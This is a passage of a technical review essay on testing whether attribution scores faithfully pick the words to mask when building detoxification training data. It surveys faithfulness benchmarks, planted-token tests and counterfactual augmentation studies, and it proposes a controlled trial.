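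Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how fast the classifier's output fell when they removed the highest-scoring pixels from over 2,000 photographs. The ranking depended heavily on what they replaced the pixels with.

They also prove that this happens with a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Replacing an input with zero changes the output by wᵢ × xᵢ, while adding random noise changes it by wᵢ times the noise. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 1 and 5. Setting each input to zero changes the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so the second input matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to each input changes the output by an average of 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Integrated gradients and gradients multiplied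 by the input are optimal for the test that replaces inputs with zero, and plain gradients are optimal for the test that adds noise.

A good stand-in would remove the information and keep the input natural, but Picard and colleagues found that the common ones do better at one only by doing worse at the other. Infilling text has the same problem, because a fluent replacement may restore the insult, while a blank removes it but leaves an odd sentence.

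*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly reports that different criteria rank the same pair of explanations differently, so the choice of criterion affects which explanation appears more faithful. Someone who wants to know whether an explanation is faithful in general has no obvious way to choose among them. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating any gap as uncertainty. A pipeline developer has an easier question, because the masks only have to work with the pipeline's one replacement operator. Results with another operator mainly show whether the scores would still work if the developer changed the infilling model.

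### Let an editor try to flip the label

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) describes a test that closely resembles a rewriting pipeline. The test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and a second language model, the editor, fills the gaps so that the text fits a different label. If the classifier's label does not change, the test masks another 10%, up to 50%. With better scores, the label should change after fewer tokens are masked.

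The classifier was Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task or used as released. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked, with the range over three editors. Lower is better, and a text whose label never flips counts as 50%.

| Scores | Short film reviews, fine-tuned | News topics, fine-tuned | News topics, off the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
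| Size of gradient | 32.2–34.8 | 42.9–45.1 | 40.0–46.8 |
| One-at-a-time deletion | 33.4–36.6 | 42.0–43.0 | 39.5–45.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.7–45.8 | 43.8–46.7 | 38.6–45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1–45.9 | 44.0–46.5 | 37.2–46.1 |
| Random order | 44.3–46.0 | 44.0–46.0 | 39.2–45.2 |

On the AG News stories, no method consistently beat random order with the off-the-shelf classifier. With the fine-tuned classifier, deletion scores beat random order with every editor, but only by 1.0 to 3.3 points. The methods differed much more on the film reviews, where gradient size and deletion scores saved about 10 points, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP were about as good as random.

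That result should concern anyone who uses CF-Detox, which orders its edits by KernelSHAP in its main experiments. It may not hold for CF-Detox, though, because CF-Detox explains a different kind of classifier. Each figure also comes from only 200 texts, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated integrated gradients with five steps, which may be too few.

They also measured how many of the altered film reviews were abnormal for the classifier, meaning less predictable than 99% of the original texts. For the off-the-shelf model, mask symbols made 93% to 99% of the texts abnormal, compared with 1% to 11% for the editors' versions. For the fine-tuned model, no replacement made more than 2.3% of the texts abnormal. A toxicity classifier with similar fine-tuning may therefore handle masked text better than a general language model, although a classifier can still mislabel a text that is normal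 by this measure.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor can exploit a weakness in the classifier, so a small mask does not show that the text has lost its toxic content. The same limitation applies to CF-Detox.

### Plant words that decide the label

Comparisons with random masks show whether the scores beat chance, but not how accurate they are, because nobody knows which words a real classifier relies on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by training classifiers whose decisive words are known.

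They invent two tokens that never occur in the data, one for each label. They insert one of the tokens at a random place in each copy of a real text and set the copy's label to match. These copies make the training set 20% larger. Two checks confirm that the planted tokens are decisive. A classifier trained on the enlarged data should correctly label almost every text that contains a planted token, and BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7%. A classifier trained only on the original data should do no better than guessing on the same texts, and every such classifier scored 50%.

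An attribution method passes if it ranks the planted tokens first. In the simplest version, one token decides the label. In a harder one, the token counts only if a second planted token is also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens decides. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, for BERT classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels:

| Scores | One token | Token that needs a second | Ordered pair |
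|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the list | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the list | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-symbol baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LIME, 100 altered texts | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each token's list of numbers into a single score. One takes the square root of the sum of squares, and the other takes the mean. With the mean, the planted token's average rank was 48, so a four-token mask would often miss it.

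Other small choices also mattered. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the score of integrated gradients with the mask-symbol baseline from 0.69 to about 0.28 in the one-token test. The ranking reversed on a recurrent classifier, where gradient length found the single token only 37% of the time and integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline always found it. LIME's perfect result with one token fell to 0.59 when the rule required a second token. The figures come from a single training run for each classifier, but the differences are too large to ignore. A developer has to test the exact configuration the pipeline will use, on more than one kind of rule.

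This test does not penalise one drawback of using gradient length for masking. A length is never negative, so words that make a text less toxic can score as high as words that make it more toxic. In "You are not an idiot", both "not" and "idiot" might get high scores. A pipeline that masked only "not" could produce "You are still an idiot". To check for this, a developer can insert the toxic and the non-toxic token into the same text and see whether the mask covers only the toxic one. The developer can also add a pair of interchangeable tokens, either of which is enough to make the label "toxic", to recreate the problem of the two insults.

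Planted tokens can also test the faithfulness measure itself. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) judges faithfulness measures by their diagnosticity, which is how often they score a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. The paper edits models to create such pairs, but a planted token provides them with less work. The pair is one mask that covers the token and another of the same size that doesn't. If the adapted drop is larger for the first mask in 95 of 100 texts, the measure works for that kind of rule. If it is larger in only 55, the infilling is probably disturbing the classifier so much that the drop is weak evidence about the mask.

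An attribution method that misses a decisive planted token is unlikely to find subtler clues. Finding the token is weaker evidence that the method will work in the pipeline, because the test uses a specially trained copy of the classifier, and the one in the pipeline may rely on many weak clues at once.

### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

Running several attribution methods and trusting the words they agree on is easier than any of these tests. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked whether such agreement is evidence that the scores are faithful. They studied features inside the small language model GPT-2 instead of words in its input. They got the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and a small classifier used 116 of them to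 predict the sentiment of film reviews.

SHAP, integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input gave fairly similar rankings of which features mattered, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful". The correlations between the three rankings and the size of these changes were only 0.20 to 0.28. The correlations with the direction of the changes were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none of these was statistically significant.

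Some of this mismatch probably comes from the design of the experiment. The attribution scores explained the small classifier, but the test measured shifts in GPT-2's own output. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one task. Even so, methods can be expected to agree even when they are wrong, because they share components. When the classifier is linear and the baseline is the same, all three methods reduce to the same formula, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than the result of one method alone.

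*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) states that if two methods that work differently give similar results, they are probably similarly faithful or similarly unfaithful. So CF-Detox's similar results with three attribution methods don't show that any of them beats a random order.

In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits with a known effect and measured the probability that the scores ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. SHAP reached 0.79 after they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, but 0.52 after they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. Attribution scores for a rewritten text may therefore be unreliable for identifying what the rewrite has lost.

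### Compare the masks with human markings

In several datasets, people have marked the words that make a text toxic. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, trained BERT to classify whole texts as toxic or not, calculated attribution scores for its outputs, and selected the tokens that scored above a tuned threshold. They measured the overlap between these tokens and the human markings as an F1 score, given here out of 100. The table shows the results for toxic comments from the 2021 SemEval competition. For the second column, they trained the model and tuned the threshold on HateXplain's social media posts instead.

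| Method | Trained on the same kind of comment | Trained on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on human markings | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Word list built from human markings | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Plain gradients | 53.6 | 33.2 |
| LIME | 45.9 | 17.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 33.7 | 17.5 |
| Best of four published word lists | 46.1 | 46.1 |

DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity with its activity for a baseline input. Integrated gradients did well in the first column, considering that BERT's training data did not show which words people had marked. In the second column, they scored below three of the four published word lists.

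The attribution formula and the test comments were the same in both columns, but the classifier and the threshold had changed. The overlap may have fallen because the HateXplain classifier had learned other signs of toxicity, because the threshold didn't suit the new comments, or because the scores described this classifier less faithfully. The overlap alone can't distinguish these causes, but it is a useful test of the whole chain from the classifier to the finished mask, which produces the training data.

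High overlap with human markings does not establish faithfulness either, since scores can peak at "idiot" when the classifier depends on "only". Basu and Chakraborty compared the win rates on the sentence pairs with the overlap between high-scoring tokens and human markings. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three models, with roughly 400 examples per model. A weak relationship could go undetected in samples this small, but a strong one would have shown up.

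The markings are also uncertain. The lowest agreement between SemEval's annotators was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 for three trained annotators, who marked either individual words or the entire sentence. Marking the entire sentence does not show which words to mask.

Schouten and colleagues also ran the methods on non-toxic comments, where nothing should be marked. With a threshold tuned on toxic comments, integrated gradients left only 20% of them unmarked. When the classifier first decided which comments were toxic and the method marked only those, the figure rose to 95%. A pipeline should therefore calculate masks only for texts that its classifier flags.

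The human markings are most informative next to the other tests. Suppose a developer tries three kinds of mask of the same size on 500 toxic comments, infills them all in the same way, and gets these invented results:

| Mask | Drop according to source classifier | Drop according to independent judge | Overlap with human markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.15 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Highest attribution scores | 0.60 | 0.22 | 30 |
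| List of insults | 0.40 | 0.45 | 46 |

Masking the highest-scored words lowers the source classifier's output four times as much as masking random words, so the scores do identify words the classifier depends on. But the improvement is much smaller according to the independent judge, and the overlap with the human markings is low. The problem is therefore probably the classifier, and a better attribution method would not help. If masking the highest-scored words had lowered the classifier's output by only 0.15, the same as masking random words, the scores would be the more likely problem. Here, the list of insults is the better source of masks until someone repairs the classifier.

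## Measuring whether better scores make a better trained model

These tests can show that a mask covers the words a classifier depends on, but not that a model trained on the edited text is better, because none of them trains a second model. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) came closest to measuring that in *A Novel Counterfactual Data Augmentation Method for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. They masked words by their integrated gradients, filled in the gaps, trained a classifier on the resulting text, and repeated the experiment with random masks.

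### Attribution masks against random masks

The classifier labels a review as positive, negative or neutral about one named feature, such as a laptop's sound. To get more training data, Wu and colleagues train a base classifier and score each token's contribution to the label. They mask the highest-scoring third of the tokens and append a phrase with a different sentiment, such as "which is great!". T5, a language model, then fills the gaps with new words that fit the phrase. They remove the phrase, label the new text and add it to the original training data.

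Their example is the complaint "Maximum sound isn't nearly as loud as it should be". The mask covers "isn", "nearly", "as", "loud" and "be". A person marking the opinion would probably include "isn't" and "loud" but not "be". T5 still rewrote the complaint as praise: "Maximum sound quality 'thumping' as it should be". The edit therefore worked even though the mask was odd.

The table shows the trained classifier's accuracy in percent:

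| Training data | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews | MAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 76.91 | 84.73 | 83.61 |
| With random masks added | 82.29 | 88.04 | 85.18 |
| With attribution masks added | 83.86 | 89.20 | 85.33 |

Masking random words produced 5.38 of the 6.95 points gained on the laptop reviews, or 77%. The share was 74% on the restaurant reviews and 91% on MAMS, a larger dataset. Choosing the words by attribution added the remaining 1.57 points on the laptop reviews (about 10 of 638 test examples), 1.16 on the restaurant reviews (about 13 of 1,120) and 0.15 on MAMS (about 2 of 1,336).

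Each figure is an average over three random seeds, and the paper does not report how much the runs varied. The test sets are also small. An accuracy of 83% on 638 examples has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Both kinds of mask were tested on the same examples, so the error on the difference is probably smaller, but it can't be calculated from the averages alone. Attribution scored higher on all three datasets, which suggests a small real benefit, at least where training data are scarce.

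EDA, another simple control, inserts, deletes and replaces words at random. It came even closer, reaching 83.07% on the laptop reviews, about five test examples behind the attribution masks. A method that deliberately replaces unimportant words reached 83.70%, but its accuracy and F1 scores on both the laptop and the restaurant reviews exactly match those of a different variant elsewhere in the paper, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. If the 83.70% is correct, it suggests that it hardly matters which words change.

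### What the labels and the loss hide

The labelling step makes wrong masks less harmful. If a random mask misses "isn't nearly as loud", the new text is still a complaint, although the edit was supposed to turn it into praise. The published rule keeps the intended label if the base classifier predicts it with enough confidence, and otherwise uses the classifier's prediction. Every new text therefore gets the label the base classifier predicts, so a complaint left by a failed edit can still be labelled correctly.

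A detoxification pipeline can't repair its data by relabeling, because its training target is a sentence. If a rewrite still contains "idiot", it is a bad target, and the pipeline can only discard it or try again. Random masks would therefore probably fall further behind attribution masks on detoxification than they did on sentiment.

The 77% may also be misleading because of the loss function. The mask comparison uses a balanced loss, which gives rarer labels more weight. In a separate experiment with the ordinary loss, Wu and colleagues report the same 76.91% for training on the original laptop reviews, but adding the attribution-masked texts raises it only to 77.79%. They seem to have trained the baseline with the ordinary loss and the augmented classifiers with the balanced one. If so, much of the gain credited to random masks may come from the change of loss. The 1.57-point difference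 between the two kinds of mask is more reliable, since both presumably used the balanced loss.

With the ordinary loss, the added texts also helped less as the classifier improved. A stronger classifier scored 83.86% on the laptop reviews both with and without them.

### When a search makes up for weak scores

Bhan and colleagues ran CF-Detox, which keeps editing until the source classifier's label flips, with three attribution methods. The comparison covers only the rewrites, not a model trained on them. Each cell below gives the percentage that the separate judge rated non-toxic, then the content preserved, for the version with a BERT classifier:

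| Dataset | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | 81.6 / 87.4 | 84.0 / 86.3 | 82.9 / 86.4 |
| MAgr | 94.4 / 88.0 | 95.5 / 85.8 | 95.1 / 84.6 |
| SBF | 86.4 / 91.5 | 86.5 / 90.4 | 87.6 / 90.2 |

They conclude that CF-Detox is robust, since three very different kinds of score all give good results. But the search keeps trying more words until the label flips, which could mask differences between the scores.

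The number of edits is a better guide. For any one dataset and classifier, the share of text left unchanged differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between the three methods. So none of them seems to rank words much worse than the others, but all three could still be close to random. Bhan and colleagues did not run the search in random order, which would have shown whether the scores help. With the scores, the search left about 87% of each DynaHate text unchanged. If a random order left only 60% unchanged, the scores would clearly be useful, but if it left 85%, they would be adding very little.

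The three methods aren't fully interchangeable either. Attention weights gave the lowest share of non-toxic rewrites and the highest content preservation in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. On DynaHate, attention's share of non-toxic rewrites was 2.4 points lower than that of integrated gradients, a difference of only 16 of 662 texts. But at the same rate, a training set of 100,000 rewrites would contain 2,400 more toxic targets with attention.

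Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how completely a strong search can hide such differences. They studied which of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B make its answers truthful. For each head, they trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones by the head's activity, then selected the 16 heads whose classifiers worked best. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of correction at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

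They then optimised the correction for each set of heads. The random heads now worked about as well as the selected ones, and both sets nearly matched a version of the model trained without restriction to particular heads. In a further test of 24 random heads, one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

The same lesson applies to experiments that rank words instead of attention heads. A developer who wants to compare attribution methods should use a weak editor, such as a single round of masking and infilling, because a strong one can succeed with almost any ranking. A strong editor is usually better for producing clean data.

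### Finding a fact and editing it

Choosing where to edit a model is also a separate question from finding where it gets its answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. They located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model gets the answer wrong, and then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that bring back the right answer seem to hold the fact. The researchers then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which edits the weights of one layer.

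The tracing results did not predict where the editing worked. Their correlation with editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets.

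Causal tracing was more informative when the edit resembled what tracing measures. In one variant, the edit had to make the model answer the noisy prompt correctly. Tracing results then had some relation to the edit's success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Later work disputes how widely this result applies. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes methods that trace the output, such as causal tracing, from those that identify the layers where the model looks up a fact. It hypothesises that editing the lookup layers is more robust, because a fact that remains in the model's internal activity could still reach the output by another route. On this view, localisation can guide editing if it identifies the right mechanism.

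Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, which *LACUNA* (2026) raises as a problem for both sides. Treating the parameters chosen by one attribution method as the true location would be circular, because other methods would then pass by agreeing with it. *LACUNA* avoids this by fixing the storage location before the model sees the data, much as planted tokens fix in advance which words decide a classifier's label.

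The nearest equivalent in text is the post with two interchangeable insults, where masking one of them changes almost nothing.

### Training on altered images

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes another method that uses attribution scores to choose training data, this time for image classifiers. It is meant to stop a classifier from relying on one feature, such as a bird's head. For a photograph of a goose, the method finds regions whose removal makes the classifier lean towards a similar class, such as coot. It blurs or smooths those regions and trains the classifier on the altered picture, still labelled "goose". It uses only alterations that reduce the classifier's lead for "goose" but leave "goose" as the predicted class.

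They compared two sources of scores. Grad-CAM derives a heatmap from gradients, while LIMA removes and restores image regions and records the effect on the output. Each has a counterfactual version that looks for the regions separating two classes. The table shows accuracy in percent with the image model CLIP. The last column tests the classifiers from the middle column on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions:

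| Training | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.50 | 71.44 | 31.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.04 | 71.57 | 31.72 |
| LIMA | 90.41 | 71.78 | 32.03 |
| Counterfactual Grad-CAM | 89.14 | 71.80 | 32.18 |
| Counterfactual LIMA | 91.14 | 72.35 | 34.77 |
| Counterfactual LIMA with mixed fill | 92.74 | 77.14 | 49.67 |

The results depended on which method produced the scores. On ImageNet-100, counterfactual LIMA was two points ahead of counterfactual Grad-CAM, which did worse than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues blame Grad-CAM's coarse and unstable heatmaps. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the faithfulness of either method in this comparison.

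The fill used in the selected regions often mattered more than the scores that selected them. The last row keeps counterfactual LIMA but fills the regions with a mixture of the image's coarse outlines, a blurred copy and an average colour. On ImageNet-R, the better scores had added 3.14 points and the new fill added another 14.90. On ImageNet-100, the gains were 1.64 and 1.60 points. The gain on ImageNet-R is surprisingly large given that only a final layer was trained on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder, so it needs replication.

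The experiment has no control that hides random regions of the image. Random hiding might also teach a classifier to use more features, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain depends on attribution. The full method also took 54% more time than ordinary training, and hiding random regions would avoid most of that extra time.

### Training language models on a rewritten corpus

For detoxification, the best evidence that rewritten text can change a language model comes from a method without attribution scores. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote a hate-speech dataset and trained four language models on the result. Their pipeline, HSPD, asks a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite each toxic text. At every step, it compares that model's next-word probabilities with those of a small model trained on the toxic originals. If δ measures the distance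 between the two distributions, the strength of the correction is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

This is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they disagree more. The pipeline then lowers the logits of the words the toxic model favours most, and a larger α suppresses more words more strongly. It generates several candidates, averages each one's similarity to the original and its non-toxicity (measured by the classifier Detoxify), and selects the candidate with the highest average.

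The table shows results for GPT2-XL. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. The new category is disability, which did not occur in the rewritten data:

| Text used for training | Toxicity, same categories | Toxicity, new category | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 17.5 |
| Rewrites from a prompt alone | 0.48 | 0.38 | 15.8 |
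| Rewrites with toxic words suppressed | 0.26 | 0.29 | 15.9 |
| Full pipeline | 0.18 | 0.19 | 21.5 |

The score fell from 0.54 in the untreated model to 0.18 in the treated one, and the other three models improved by similar or larger amounts. The abstract gives the fall as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the two best competing methods.

Identifying toxic words clearly helped here, since suppressing them lowered toxicity from 0.48 to 0.26. But Shao and colleagues found those words by comparing two language models, as in MaRCo. They also didn't suppress an equal number of random words, so part of the drop might come from steering the rewriter away from its usual wording.

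The signal mattered less with a larger rewriter. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, suppressing toxic words had almost no effect. If this holds for still larger models, attribution scores would add little, because the rewriter can find the insult without them.

Detoxify both selected the rewrites and scored the trained models, so the experiment has no independent measure of toxicity. The full pipeline also made GPT2-XL's continuations less varied. The number of different three-word sequences, relative to the continuations' length, fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The prompts concern minorities and other social groups, and a model that had learned to avoid mentioning those groups would probably get lower toxicity scores from a classifier biased against their names. Shao and colleagues report no measure of whether mentions of the groups became less common.

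### Does faithfulness matter if the results are good?

If a rewriter trained on attribution masks removes insults, keeps the meaning and leaves harmless sentences alone, it may not seem to matter whether the scores were faithful, because users see only the rewritten sentences. Faithful scores can even make the training data worse, as when the biased classifier's faithful scores lead the pipeline to mask "gay".

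Measures of faithfulness can also be poor guides to usefulness. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people and six attribution methods. Participants saw images with a classifier's outputs and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's output on new images without maps. The maps helped in two of three tasks, but the most useful ones were not the most faithful by the standard deletion test, and the relation between usefulness and faithfulness was, if anything, slightly negative.

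That is only indirect evidence about training data. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) requires a useful explanation to be intelligible as well as faithful because people need to understand it, but a masking pipeline needs only a ranking. The deletion test's ranking also depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result, a strong correlation between faithfulness and the quality of rewrites. In its system, the words with the highest attribution scores for a BERT classifier go into a prompt, and a larger language model rewrites the text so that its label changes. The paper ranks four attribution methods by faithfulness and by rewrite quality. On news stories, the ranking by sufficiency (how well the highest-scoring words alone preserve the output) matched the ranking by quality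 perfectly.

Four methods can come in only 24 orders, so a perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance of being luck. Wang and colleagues used three measures of faithfulness on two datasets, which makes six comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match would be

1 − (23/24)⁶ ≈ 23%

On film reviews, the other two measures tracked quality instead. Some individual results also conflict with the conclusion. With the largest language model on news stories, plain gradients were the least faithful method, yet rewrites based on them changed the label 77% of the time, compared with 45% for LIME and 39% for SHAP. Those rewrites needed much larger edits. The paper doesn't train a model on the rewrites, and the language model that wrote them also judged whether the label had changed.

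Faithfulness still matters, partly because a trial covers only the texts in it. Suppose an attribution method always gives the first word a high score, and most insults in the trial open the comment, as in "Idiots, the library is closed." The masks will look excellent in that trial, but on another forum, where people put the insult at the end, the same method will mask "The". A faithful method would give the insult a high score there too, provided the classifier still recognised it.

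Faithful scores can also expose a faulty classifier. If a platform tells someone it changed their comment because of a particular word, that explanation should be true even if the rewrite is fine.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats faithfulness and usefulness as separate evaluations, with usefulness measured by success in the intended task. If the scores' only purpose is to select words for training data, the decision to use them should depend on the trained model's performance. A claim about how the classifier works needs evidence of faithfulness, which good training results can't provide. Better-looking scores don't guarantee a better model either, since training for them hardly improved the model in Dembinsky and colleagues' image experiment.

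### A trial of the scores

A trial for a detoxification pipeline needs at least four arms, each of which produces training pairs from the same toxic comments:

| Arm | How it edits a comment | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Masks and infills the highest-scoring words | |
| Random | Masks and infills random nouns, verbs and adjectives | The choice of words matters |
| Word list | Masks and infills words from a list of insults | The scores find more than obvious insults |
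| Language-model rewriting | Rewrites the whole sentence from a prompt | Choosing words first helps |

The same language model should do both the infilling and the rewriting. Otherwise, the fourth arm may do better only because its language model writes better text. The second model, the loss and the number of training steps must also be the same in every arm. The sentiment experiment shows how changing the loss can obscure the effect of the data.

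Every arm gets the same edit budget, for example two changed words in a 20-word comment. The developer should count the changes between the original and the finished rewrite, because infilling sometimes restores a masked word. For the rewriting arm, the developer can generate several versions and keep the one closest to the budget, without using a toxicity classifier.

The word list will run out of matches in some comments. Adding random words would use up the budget but give this arm pointless edits. A second comparison, in which each arm stops when it has nothing more to change, shows whether the equal budget disadvantaged the list.

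If a toxicity filter discards failed rewrites, each arm ends up with different comments, and the weakest arm may keep only the comments that are easy to rewrite. The main comparison should therefore use every comment in every arm, without filtering. A second run can add the pipeline's usual filter to test whether the difference between arms remains.

Three training runs per arm are probably too few. Suppose the percentage of toxic outputs has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. With three runs per arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is about 2.3 points, so a real difference of 1.5 points could easily go unnoticed. With ten runs per arm, the margin is about 0.9 points. Each run should draw new random masks and repeat the infilling as well as the training, so that the measured variation includes the effect of every random step.

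The independent judge can be a classifier trained on different labels, and people who don't know which arm produced which sentence can also rate a few hundred of the outputs. The trial should measure four things:

- **Toxicity:** the share of outputs that the independent judge rates toxic.
- **Meaning:** the share that human raters consider faithful to the original, apart from the insult.
- **Identity mentions:** how often words such as "Muslim" or "gay" survive in sentences where they are harmless. Polite sentences belong in this test too, because the right output there is an exact copy.
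- **Performance on new data:** the same three measures on comments from another platform, including microaggressions and insults that did not occur in the training pairs.

### Which result would justify the scores

The scores are worth keeping if the attribution arm produces fewer toxic outputs than both the random arm and the word list, by more than the margin of error, on both new and familiar data. It must also lose no more of the meaning and no more identity mentions than they do. The developer should set the acceptable loss, for example one percentage point, before seeing the results.

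Attribution scores have to beat a word list as well as the random arm, because a word list that does equally well takes less compute and is easier to inspect. The lead also has to appear on a classifier other than the source classifier.

If rewriting the text with a language model gives better results at an acceptable cost, the pipeline no longer needs masks, however good the attribution scores are. If rewriting and attribution-based masking perform about equally well, attribution may still be preferable where the unmasked words must stay unchanged.

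A developer can use this experiment to decide whether to use the scores they already have. Testing whether better scores would produce a better model requires another experiment, in which only the quality of the scores varies. The developer can shuffle the scores among the words within each comment, doing this for 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the comments, and train a model on each version. Masks based on words that people marked as toxic can add a reference point at the high-quality end.

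If toxicity rises steadily as more comments get shuffled scores, and the human-marked words do much better than the unshuffled scores, a better way of choosing words is likely to help. That could mean a better attribution method or a better classifier, depending on which of them causes the bad masks. If the results barely change until most of the scores are shuffled, and the human-marked words do no better, improving the scores is unlikely to help, and the developer should work on the infilling instead.
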